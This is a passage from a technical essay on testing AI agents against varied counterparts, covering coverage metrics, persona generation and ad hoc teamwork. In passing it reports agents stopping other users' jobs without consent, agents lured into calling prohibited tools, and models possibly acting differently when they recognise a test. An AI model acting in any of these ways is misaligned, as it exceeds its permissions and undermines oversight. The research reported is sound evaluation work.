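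In the tests, the agents played with fixed partners, trained partners of limited ability, and some hand-written ones. In the action-matching game, for example, a "stubborn" partner repeats one action until it sees the other player choose a particular second action, then plays that second action from then on. The table shows average scores in two of the games as a percentage of the possible range.

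| Game | Training method | With fixed partners | With trained adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions, each with a different value | Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| | ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| Building an object, all methods equally valuable | SyKLRBR | 87.6 | 8.6 |
| | ConventionPlay | 83.1 | 83.2 |

SyKLRBR is an earlier method that trains agents in levels, each level learning to play with those below it. Its agents were among the best at building objects with fixed partners but nearly useless with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues explain such drops in performance as a deadlock, where each player waits for the other to commit to a method. Fixed partners always commit, so testing with more of them would not have exposed the problem. An evaluator counting goals would have reported complete coverage after the first partner, since there was only one goal.

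Where conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 10–50% higher than the other methods with adaptive partners. It scored up to 5% lower with fixed partners, because trying a better convention wastes a few rounds on a partner who cannot switch. The best method therefore depends on how many partners in deployment can adapt. These were small games in which the researchers knew every convention in advance, and nobody has a complete list of conventions for supplier negotiations.

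Different goals can also lead to the same conduct, as when a spiteful seller and a high-cost seller refuse the same prices. One way to tell which differences matter is to compare the *best response* to each counterpart, which is the policy that does best against it.

### Goals that overlap only in part

In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) dropped the usual assumption in ad hoc teamwork that everyone has the same goal. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid with a reward tile in each corner. A corner gives a reward only if both agents go there, and that reward may be 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. A tile in the centre gives only 0.2, but an agent can collect it alone. The sensible choice depends on whether the agents want any of the same corners, and their goals may overlap fully, partly or not at all.

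An agent can go wrong in three ways. It can pursue something worth nothing to it, wait for help that the other agent has no reason to give, or settle for the centre when a better joint goal was available. An agent cannot wait in vain for help from a partner that shares all its goals, so a test with only fully cooperative partners could not reveal that failure, however many partners it included. Missing a joint goal is likewise impossible when the two agents share no goals. When the goals did not overlap, an agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. With partial or full overlap, the same agent did about as well as a reference player that knew everyone's goals.

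This kind of test needs to cover combinations of the counterpart's goal and the system's goal. For example, a buyer in a hurry will find a seller who wants a quick sale easy to deal with, but a buyer who wants time to compare suppliers may find the same seller a nuisance.

How visible the goals are also matters. The agents in these experiments received a noisy signal of what their partner wanted. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared two versions of their own method, one of which also learned to predict the partner's actions. In a fruit-collecting game, prediction raised the average score by 5.5% when the signal was clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. If a simulated seller announces its aims in its first message, the test will not show whether the purchasing agent is bad at working them out.

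### The Concordia Contest

The largest public test of language-model agents with unfamiliar counterparts is the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and results. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding software, such as the memory and the sequence of questions the model had to answer before acting.

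The agents took part in five kinds of text-based social situation. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers designed a set of *background strategies* for the counterparts by hand, based on their intuitions about common human behaviour, rather than drawing the counterparts' goals from a distribution. Some counterparts were naively altruistic, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

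Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In *resident* mode, most players were copies of the submitted agent and a minority followed the background strategy. This tested whether the agent's way of cooperating still worked when outsiders were present. In *visitor* mode, one submitted agent joined a group that mostly followed the background strategy, and had to learn the group's conventions and adapt to them.

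Teams could practise on a public set of scenarios for two months. The final evaluation used 14 new ones, with counterparts the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign that the agents had become too specialised to those scenarios. This evidence is self-reported, but it is what one would expect if good results with familiar counterparts carry over poorly to new ones.

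Changing the counterparts also changed the ranking. The five best agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first against the organisers' counterparts came last of the six by the same rating system and fourth by three other methods. The winner of this final round had previously ranked fourth.

Two entries show how a test's structure can influence the design of the agents. One was designed to recognise whether it was in resident or visitor mode and switch strategy. Another tried to detect copies of itself to cooperate with them. Both ideas make sense in a contest where half the design has agents meet their own copies, but they would help a deployed purchasing agent only if its suppliers happened to use the same software.

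The score of 0.426 is little evidence about today's models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2. It is also an average over counterparts that the organisers selected mostly for cooperation. They built the situations so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone, and in most of them the other players were open to this. Only some of the evaluation scenarios included groups that offered no chance to cooperate. That suits a contest about cooperative skill, but a company worried about spiteful sellers would learn very little from the score, because an agent could score high and still sign whatever a hostile counterpart offers.

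### Groups of counterparts

A purchasing agent may deal with several sellers at once, and some failures appear only in groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents that each served a different user while all the users shared one resource. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to run their computing jobs, and the total budget was too small for all the jobs. The best plan was to run the most valuable jobs first. Among agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action during the run in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger groups also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the whole explanation, but an evaluator who tested only small groups would have missed the drop.

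The model behind the other agents also mattered. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those based on Claude Opus 5 never did. The effect of letting agents message one another varied by task. In the computing task, messaging raised the Opus 5 agents' result from 7% to 30% of the best possible. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, the same model succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them.

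One experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping. Nine agents at a time chose between services, and at most eight of their requests could succeed. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and varied between agents in others. Both arrangements used the same numbers and prompts overall, so a list of the individual agents would be the same for both. The agents also chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements, but the groups with different numbers completed markedly more requests in two of the models.

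Drawing each counterpart separately from the goal prior misses correlations between their goals. In the purchasing example, 5% of sellers are spiteful to some degree. If three sellers bid for a contract and their goals are independent, the chance that all three are spiteful is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if all three use the same negotiating software, and 5% of such programs are spiteful, the chance is one in 20, even though the overall share of spiteful sellers is still 5%.

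Covering every mixture quickly becomes impractical as groups get larger. With four kinds of seller, there are 20 possible groups of three and 969 possible groups of sixteen, ignoring order. An evaluator has to choose among them, for example by prioritizing groups the company expects to meet and groups with only one kind of seller.

### Testing properties instead of whole interactions

Some researchers doubt that evaluations should be based on simulated interactions at all. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that current language-model agents are often not competent enough at pursuing goals for the outcomes to be informative. Two agents with conflicting goals may cooperate because neither has worked out how to gain from conflict. An evaluator could mistake this for a safe disposition, but more capable agents may behave quite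 differently. Tilli adds that small changes in wording can alter the agents' behaviour, that the classic games probably appear in models' training data, and that models may act differently when they recognise a test.

The objection about competence is strongest for prompted counterparts. It is weaker for a policy trained until it pursues its reward well, or for a hand-written rule that reliably does something harmful. With those, the main doubt is whether anyone in the real world would act that way.

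Tilli proposes testing separate properties of an agent. The list has five groups:

- what motivates the agent, including altruism and spite
- how well it understands itself and others
- how it communicates and keeps commitments
- how it deals with social norms
- how well it reasons strategically, including how easily others can exploit it

Researchers find out how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure to what extent a given agent has it. They can measure one property with many tasks, which makes it easier to rule out effects of wording or general ability. Some of these tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

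The evaluator still needs counterparts. Measuring how easily others can exploit an agent requires counterparts that try to exploit it, and Tilli notes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. The evaluator has to decide which exploiters and groups to include.

Tilli also concedes that the approach could go wrong if researchers overlook or badly define an important property, and thinks simulations could help check predictions. Suppose that the purchasing agent, reading contracts one at a time, overlooks 20% of harmful clauses. A strongly spiteful seller puts two such clauses into every contract, and either one would make the deal a loss. If the agent's oversights are independent, it should fail in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of these deals. A failure rate of 40% in simulation would roughly match this prediction. A rate of 70% would mean that something else goes wrong in a live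 negotiation, such as the agent giving way under pressure, and the evaluator would have to look for a property missing from the list.

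## Measuring coverage of a declared space of goals or behaviours

An evaluator who can build a seller for any goal still has to decide which sellers to build and how many are enough. The evaluator can do this without data on real sellers by declaring the dimensions on which sellers can differ, such as spite or patience, and a range for each. Every possible seller is then a point in this space, and the evaluator measures how much of the space the simulated sellers cover.

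*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for judging whether an AI agent's tests are adequate, so practitioners decide project by project. Most available coverage measures come from geometry and from the testing of cars and aircraft, and they can give very different figures for the same tests.

### Five sellers on one axis

Suppose the evaluator declares a single dimension, α, ranging from −1 to 1, and simulates five sellers with α = −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

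| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | Divide the range into ten equal bins and count those that contain a seller | 40% |
| Radius coverage | Find the share of the range within a fixed distance of a seller | 40%, 50% or 80%, at a radius of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 |
| Convex hull | Measure the stretch between the outermost sellers (with more dimensions, the smallest convex shape that contains them all) | 30% |
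| Largest empty region | Take the point farthest from any seller and measure its distance to the nearest one | 0.9 |
| Average pairwise distance | Average the distances between all pairs of sellers | 0.3 |

At a radius of 0.1, the five simulated sellers together cover the stretch from −0.2 to 0.6, which is 0.8 of a range 2 long, or 40%. Increasing the radius to 0.5 extends coverage to everything from −0.6 to 1, or 80%, which doubles the score without another test being run. The agent fails most often with strongly spiteful sellers, those with α below −0.6. They are all more than 0.5 away from the nearest simulated seller, so even the larger radius covers none of them.

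A radius of 0.5 makes sense only if the agent does about equally well with any two sellers that far apart, which the evaluator can check by testing some such pairs. With the numbers assumed here, the failure rate jumps from 5% to 40% at α = −0.6, so a large radius would be misleading near that value even if it were harmless among cooperative sellers.

The number of bins also affects the coverage figure. With twenty bins, coverage would be 25% instead of 40%. If the bins were the four kinds of seller in the company's records, it would be 75%, because only the strongly spiteful kind has no sellers.

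Convex hull coverage depends only on the outermost sellers. Adding one seller at α = −1 would raise it from 30% to 75%, but would raise radius coverage at 0.1 only from 40% to 45%. The average distance between sellers can be higher when they are clumped than when they are spread out. It is 1.2 for three sellers at −1 and two at 1, compared with 1.0 for five sellers spread evenly from −1 to 1. The largest empty region is the most useful measure here because it shows where the evaluator should build the next seller: at α = −1, the point farthest from any existing seller.

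### Adding dimensions

Real sellers differ in more than spite. If the evaluator declares six dimensions and divides each into ten bins, the space has a million cells. Each test fills at most one cell, so 300 tests can fill at most 0.03% of them. Radius coverage also shrinks as dimensions are added. With a radius of 0.5, a single seller in the middle of the space covers half of one axis but only about 0.13% of a space with six axes of the same length. In that larger space, 300 sellers whose covered regions didn't overlap would cover about 38%.

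A large dataset doesn't help if it is repetitive. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Five variables, including the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, gave 55,296,000 cells. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the system's previous advice. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects filled only 6,455 of the remaining cells, or 3.36%.

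They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision, such as a large difference in altitude with only seconds left. This left 76,416 cells. Coverage fell slightly, to 2.62%, but the list of cells still to test became about 60% shorter. They could remove these combinations because the laws of motion rule out a collision in them. The purchasing company has no such laws to shorten its list, since a seller could be both spiteful and in a hurry.

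Counting combinations of only two dimensions at a time also limits the number of cells. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, takes a weighted average of the share of bins filled on each dimension and the share of cells filled for selected pairs of dimensions. Six dimensions of ten bins each give 60 single bins and 1,500 cells for all the pairs. Because 300 well-chosen tests can fill all of these, an evaluator could report 100% coverage for tests that fill 0.03% of the million cells in the full space.

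Covering pairs is a reasonable compromise if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. But the purchasing agent might fail only when a seller is spiteful, has another buyer waiting and can change the delivery terms. Six dimensions with ten bins each give 20,000 three-way combinations, and 300 tests can cover at most 6,000 of them.

Simulating more people doesn't keep pace with the number of combinations either. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 8.3 billion simulated people with 1,290 dimensions, such as age, English proficiency and risk tolerance. Even if every dimension had only two values, 8.3 billion people could cover all the combinations of at most 32 dimensions. Li and colleagues draw traits in plausible combinations rather than trying to fill every one, and exclude, for instance, people whose main language is English but who speak no English.

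### Covering the range or matching the population

An evaluator who can't fill every cell has to choose between spreading the sellers widely and keeping them in realistic proportions. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) calls the realistic option *density matching* and argues against it for stress tests. Rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures, but a realistic population contains few such users, so a system can look more robust than it is. The paper instead recommends *support coverage*, in which the simulated people span all possible traits and opinions, however rare.

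Simply asking a language model for diverse simulated people produces results that cluster around agreeable stereotypes, so Paglieri and colleagues searched for a program that would generate a more diverse set.

1. A language model turned 50 short descriptions into questionnaires, on subjects from job losses caused by AI in 2035 to trust during the Salem witch trials. Each questionnaire typically had two or three axes, such as how threatening and how promising a person finds AI, and asked for agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The researchers kept ten questionnaires for the final test.
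2. A generator program produced 25 people for each questionnaire. It first wrote an outline of each person, including a position on the axes, and then expanded the outlines into full descriptions.
3. A language model answered the questionnaire as each person. The average answer on each axis gave the person's measured position.
4. Software scored the 25 positions on six measures: radius coverage, hull volume, the largest empty region, the average distance between people, the smallest distance between any two, and the difference from an evenly spread population.
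5. AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection, had a language model rewrite the generator's code. It kept the versions that scored best on each measure and repeated this for 500 rounds.

Because the search was over code rather than individual people, it produced a generator that works for new subjects. Using six measures also made the search harder to game, since a few extreme people can enlarge the hull while leaving its middle empty.

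On the ten held-out questionnaires, the best generator reached a coverage of 0.82. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics, reached 0.73, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when asked to maximise diversity reached 0.65. Three language models judged between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 generated people to be realistic, so the extra diversity did not come from absurd characters.

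Paglieri and colleagues set the radius so that an ideally spread population of the same size would cover 99% of the space. The figure of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that the generator found 82% of possible opinions. A larger population gets a smaller radius. For the α axis, five ideally placed sellers need a radius of 0.2 to cover the whole range, and ten need only 0.1. The five sellers in the example would score 50% under this rule. Adding an exact copy of each would lower the score to 40%, although the agent would still have faced all the same sellers.

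This helps explain why, when the researchers generated 100 people instead of 25, the best generator's coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while the volume of its hull rose from 0.36 to 0.68. The demographic personas' coverage fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.31, but that comparison is doubtful because the average distance between these personas also fell, from 2.56 to 0.90. The average distance between randomly drawn people should not depend on the number drawn, so something besides the population size probably changed between the two tests.

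### Re-sampling to a realistic population

Paglieri and colleagues also claim that a population with full support can be re-sampled to match any target distribution. If so, an evaluator could build one widely spread population, use it to look for failures, and then re-sample it to forecast how often those failures will happen.

This is true in principle, but a real population is finite. Suppose the evaluator spreads 25 sellers evenly over α from −1 to 1. Five are strongly spiteful, which is useful for finding failures, but only one is self-interested, with an α of zero. To match the company's records, in which 70% of sellers are self-interested, the evaluator would have to draw that one seller 70% of the time. If that seller happens to be unusually patient, the evaluator will forecast as if most of the market were unusually patient. Building more self-interested sellers could fix this, but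 it would require new tests, which re-sampling was meant to avoid.

The population may also lack the full support that the claim assumes. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 people from their best generator with 1,000 real respondents to a standard personality questionnaire. The generated people covered 62.9% of the real distribution, while the demographic personas covered 51.5%. Re-sampling cannot recover the remaining 37.1%, because the generated population includes nobody from that part of the distribution.

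Re-sampling also requires a target distribution, because a population that spans the whole range of spite doesn't show how many real sellers are spiteful. The evaluator therefore still needs a prior over goals, and any errors in that prior carry over to the re-sampled population.

### From answers to behaviour

Paglieri and colleagues measured their simulated people mainly by questionnaire answers, which may not match how those people act. For example, a simulated seller could strongly agree that revenge is worth a loss and then accept every reasonable offer.

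Several experiments suggest that language models often behave this way. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models a more agreeable or more self-controlled persona. This clearly changed how the models described themselves, but mostly had no reliable effect on their sycophancy or risk-taking. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' answers to statements were poor predictors of their choices in closely matched scenarios. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) covered 11 models and four kinds of behaviour, and found that self-reports are useful only under some conditions.

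Results are better for behaviours that the evaluator specifies directly. Li and colleagues ran 400 trials on ten behavioural attributes, and the simulated users correctly showed or withheld the behaviour in 366 of them. An instruction such as "refuse the first offer" may therefore be more reliable than a description of a spiteful personality.

Paglieri and colleagues also checked behaviour by having simulated people tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Those from other generators stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while those from the evolved generator ranged from calm to furious. The researchers caution that automatic measures of diversity in free text are noisy because they do not reliably separate differences in meaning from differences in style.

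A fixed position on an axis may also misdescribe a person. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue from three decades of personality research that people's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. They prove, under two assumptions, that simulations with fixed personas cannot reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to it and its circumstances, however detailed the personas are. For example, one value of α can't describe a seller who is self-interested with human buyers but turns spiteful after discovering that the buyer is an AI.

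An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by placing each seller according to its behaviour, rather than asking about spite. The evaluator could record the lowest price the seller accepts, how quickly it concedes, and how much profit it gives up to insert a clause that hurts the company. This requires extra negotiations with every seller, but the coverage figure would describe behaviour that the purchasing agent faced.

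### Situations on the road

Researchers who test self-driving cars have measured situations for years. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort recorded driving into scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle behind in the left lane". They then calculate

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(tag, category)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

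where N is the number of recorded scenarios in a category that carry a given tag, and n is the number the evaluator wants for each combination. The minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one. If the evaluator wants ten scenarios of each kind, 100,000 examples of following a car still count as ten.

The researchers applied this to more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 but lower for n = 100, because some combinations were rare. For example, only 12 scenarios combined a lane change by the car under study, a vehicle behind it in the next lane, and another vehicle changing lane to the right.

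A second measure was the share of recorded moments that belonged to at least one scenario. The ten categories covered about 75%. In the rest, the road near the car was empty or the traffic fitted none of the categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for having no vehicle in front would raise the figure to 100%. This would require no new driving. Two very broad categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also give 100%, but they would record almost nothing about what the other drivers did.

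For this reason, de Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from *completeness*. Coverage is the extent to which the scenarios include the aspects that the evaluator has declared relevant. Completeness is the extent to which the data and scenarios are free of missing details. Coverage can be 100% even if the recordings lack the path of an important vehicle. The researchers offer formulas for coverage but leave measuring completeness to future work.

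Tests can also have high coverage and still be ineffective. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing*, simulated pedestrians crossed a two-lane road in front of a self-driving car. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path when the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, 3.8% of tests were interesting when the pedestrian moved randomly, compared with 16.0% when it was trained by reinforcement learning. The random pedestrian still had high situation coverage, partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting. A pedestrian that quickly produced an interesting test therefore passed through fewer situations.

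A declared space can include behaviour that nobody has recorded. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) describes a planner for self-driving cars that must allow for any physically possible behaviour by other drivers. Recorded data seldom include emergencies such as sudden braking, so an expert declares the limits of each quantity, such as the gap that another driver wants at a junction, which can't usefully exceed the range of the car's sensors. The planner divides the range of possible gaps into parts, estimates which part the other driver is in, and prepares for the worst behaviour within each part.

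A tester could use the same idea by searching each cell for the seller that does the most harm, rather than accepting any seller that falls there. But α has no physical limits. A seller at α = −2 would give up as much as $2 to cost the company $1, and the evaluator who declared a range from −1 to 1 assumed that no such seller matters. If the range ran from −2 to 2, coverage at a radius of 0.5 would be 40% instead of 80%.

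### The structure of an agent system

Evaluators can also measure how much of the AI system their tests have exercised. Some AI systems consist of several agents that use different tools and hand work to one another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, draw such a system as a graph and derive a list of test obligations from it. The tests should reach every agent, make each agent use every permitted tool, tempt it to use every forbidden tool, and trigger every handover.

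One example is an airline's customer-service system with three agents. One agent directs requests to the other two, which answer questions and change seats. There are 13 obligations to cover: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden ones and four handovers. For each obligation, a language model writes a customer's message that should trigger the required event. If the event doesn't happen, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to a total of five attempts. In another system, the model needed four attempts to write a request that made an agent hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent instead of replying in Spanish itself.

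The ten systems in the study had 403 obligations. The tests met 54 of 75 obligations for permitted tools and 36 of 48 for handovers according to the paper's abstract, but 45 of 65 and 31 of 41 according to its itemised results. Only the itemised results add up to the total of 403. Either way, the tests met roughly 70% of the tool obligations and 75% of the handover obligations. Most of the misses involved agents several handovers away from the start, agents with overlapping roles, or tools that the test software could not call properly.

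The tests for forbidden tools are the most informative about safety. In 23 of 248 cases, a message led an agent to try to call a tool that its developers had prohibited. Kahani and Bagherzadeh do not count the absence of a prohibited call as evidence that a restriction works, since the agent may never have had a reason to break it. They ran each test series once, with the older model GPT-4.1-mini, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

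Structural coverage has a natural total, but it measures how much of the system has been tested rather than the range of counterparts it has faced. If the purchasing agent consisted of one agent for prices and another for contracts, a single friendly seller could exercise every tool and handover, giving the company 100% structural coverage without any test against a spiteful seller.

### Dimensions that nobody declared

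Leaving an item off the declared list tends to raise the coverage score. In the airline example, suppose the developers forgot to forbid the question-answering agent from changing seats. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method creates no obligation for an undeclared combination of agent and tool, so the number of obligations would fall from 13 to 12. A test series that had met all the obligations except this one would then score 100% instead of 92%, even though the system had become less safe.

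The same thing happens with sellers. Five sellers at α = −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 cover the whole α axis at a radius of 0.2. Suppose sellers also differ in patience, on another scale from −1 to 1, and all five have a patience of zero. If the evaluator adds patience to the list, the same five sellers cover only 16% of the space. The evaluator could not have detected this gap from the original figure of 100%.

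Careful engineers can make this kind of omission deliberately. Stefani and colleagues fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed, so even complete coverage of their 76,416 cells would include no encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. The motorway recordings contain only cars and trucks, so 100% coverage of them provides no evidence about pedestrians. Both choices are reasonable for a demonstration if everyone who uses the coverage figure knows about them.

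The driving industry distinguishes the *operational design domain*, the conditions developers designed a vehicle for, from the *target operational domain*, the conditions it will actually meet. De Gelder and colleagues measure coverage of the design domain but leave open how to measure how much of the target domain the design domain includes. For a negotiating agent, the gap between the two domains may grow after release as sellers adapt to the agent.

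An evaluator can find some missing dimensions by looking for unexplained differences in the results. If, over many deals, the purchasing agent never fails with one seller at α = −0.3 but fails 30% of the time with another at the same α, the two sellers must differ in something that is not on the declared list. This works only if the simulated sellers differ in that respect. If all of them are patient, the results will not show the agent's failures with impatient sellers. To find such dimensions, the evaluator has to look beyond the declared list, for example at records of how real sellers behave.

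## Measuring coverage by the responses that counterparts require

An evaluator can spread sellers evenly over every declared trait and still run much the same test many times, because the sellers may all require the same response. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork therefore look at the responses that counterparts require from the system under test. On this view, two counterparts are different tests only if the system must respond to them differently, and coverage is the share of the necessary responses that the tests require.

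### When two counterparts are the same test

*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls two counterparts *strategically equivalent* if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going.

In a version of their example game, a partner picks red, green or blue, and the player has two moves. One earns a point if the partner picked red or blue, and the other earns a point if the partner picked green. The same move is best against a partner who always picks red and one who always picks blue, even though those partners never make the same choice. Partners can also pick at random in any proportions, which gives infinitely many policies. These fall into only three classes, depending on whether the partner picks green less than half the time, more than half, or exactly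 half. In the last case, both moves are equally good.

Exact equivalence is too strict for bargaining over a price. Suppose the purchasing agent makes each seller one final offer for the item that costs $60 to supply and is worth $100 to the company. The best offer is the lowest price the seller will accept, which is about $77.78 for a seller with α = −0.8 and $76.47 for one with α = −0.7. Each value of α has a different best offer, so counting responses would be no easier than counting goals.

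The evaluator can fix this by allowing some tolerance. Offering both sellers $77.78 earns the company 94% of the best possible result with the less spiteful one, so with a tolerance of 10%, one response covers both. Offering both $76.47 would not work, because the more spiteful seller would refuse.

### The cross-play matrix

A *cross-play matrix* shows how well each response works with each counterpart. In this invented example, the system can respond to each of three counterparts with x or y.

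| Response | Score with A | Score with B | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| y | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Response x is best with A and B, and y is best with C. An evaluator who tests with A and B covers two of the three counterparts but only one of the two necessary responses. A system that can only give response x would get a perfect result, but would then earn 2 with C instead of the possible 8. Testing with A and C takes no more work and covers both responses.

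*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a *coverage set* as a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible counterpart. A coverage set is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any policy would leave some counterpart without a best response. Here the minimum coverage set consists of x and y.

A system can do well without using either of them. Suppose a third response, z, earns 9, 8 and 7 against the three counterparts. It is never the best response, so it is not in the minimum coverage set. But a system that cannot tell the counterparts apart should choose z, because it averages 8, compared with 7 for x and 5 for y. If failure means earning less than 5, z never fails. Best responses are also defined for known counterparts, so they leave out the work of identifying the counterpart, which can be the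 hardest part of a negotiation.

Minimum coverage sets, which Rahman, Cui and Stone use to choose training partners, can mislead an evaluator who uses them to choose tests. Suppose the purchasing agent's only decision is whether to read the delivery terms, and reading them never lowers its payoff. Reading is then a best response to every seller, so the minimum coverage set contains a single policy, and a test with one friendly seller would count as full coverage. But an agent that never reads the terms would pass that test and still lose money with spiteful sellers.

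Lauffer and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake. It puts the two sellers in different classes because not reading is also a best response to a friendly seller but not to a spiteful one. This makes the definition safer for testing, though it can require more counterparts.

Even within one class, a test with one counterpart may not predict the result with another. A and B both require x, but a flawed system could earn 9 with A and 1 with B. Lauffer and colleagues also offer a finer classification, but it compares only the payoffs of best responses, not how much payoff a mistake loses. If resources allow, evaluators should test several counterparts from each class, especially where mistakes greatly reduce the payoff.

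### Finding counterparts that need new responses

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to generate partners that require different responses. The paper illustrates the need for this with two players who earn a reward by reaching the same one of two landmarks. Several partners might take very different routes to one landmark, and they would count as highly diverse on a measure based on routes. But the right response to all of them is to go to that landmark, so an agent trained with them would never learn to go to the other one. The paper describes such differences between partners as superficial.

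The method trains partners together with the best responses to them. It rewards high scores when a response is paired with its own partner and low scores when it is paired with a different one. Agents trained with these partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than agents whose training partners differed only in their routes or actions.

This objective can overlook a necessary response that also works fairly well with other partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone show this in a game where two players each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet in either top corner and 8 if they meet in either bottom corner. If one goes to the top and the other to the bottom, they earn 6. If they go to different corners on the same level, they earn nothing.

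Four partners, each heading for a different corner, require four different responses. Their four matched scores add up to 36 and their twelve mismatched scores to 48. If they are replaced with two partners for each top corner, the matched scores add up to 40, and so do the mismatched ones. An objective that adds the matched scores and subtracts any fixed multiple of the mismatched ones will therefore always rate the duplicates higher, although they require only two of the four responses.

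Rahman, Cui and Stone's method, L-BRDiv, instead requires each response to beat all the others by a small margin when paired with its own partner, and adjusts the penalties during training to achieve this. It found all four responses in the corner game, unlike the earlier methods. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting the objects, it found five of the six necessary responses in three runs and four in another.

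The researchers could calculate that share because they knew the total was six. In most settings there are infinitely many possible counterparts, so nobody can check them all to list the best responses. Without a known total, a count of the responses found is only pseudo-coverage.

### How ZSC-Eval chooses and scores partners

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned best-response diversity into a tool for testing *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent has to cooperate with a partner it has never practised with. It works as follows in the cooking game Overcooked.

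1. The software draws a goal for each partner. The partner values the game's own reward, plus or minus amounts for up to three kinds of event, such as picking up an onion or a dish. No weight can be larger than 20.
2. It trains the partner on this reward alongside a second cook, who receives only the game's reward. The second cook becomes the partner's approximate best response.
3. It discards any pair that cannot deliver a single soup.
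4. It describes each best response by the average number of times each kind of event happens in a game.
5. It calculates how similar the best responses are and selects partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.
6. It adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.
7. The system under test plays with all of them, and the software compares its scores with those of the best responses.

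The researchers generated up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and selected up to 30 partners.

The selection in step 5 uses a determinant. To find the similarity of two best responses, the software multiplies their counts for each kind of event and adds up the products. The similarities of all the pairs form a matrix, and a larger determinant means greater diversity. Suppose one best response picks up 10 onions and no dishes, and another picks up 9 onions and 1 dish. The determinant is

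100 × 82 − 90² = 100

If the other response picked up no onions and 10 dishes, the determinant would be 100 × 100 − 0² = 10,000.

With only two kinds of event, though, the determinant for any three responses is zero, however different they are. The evaluator therefore needs at least as many kinds of event as there are partners to select. Event counts also leave out what happened in each event and the order of events. A purchasing agent that challenges three harmful clauses would look the same as one that challenges three harmless clauses and signs the harmful ones.

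The final score is *Best Response Proximity*. For each partner, it is

system's score with the partner / best response's score with the partner

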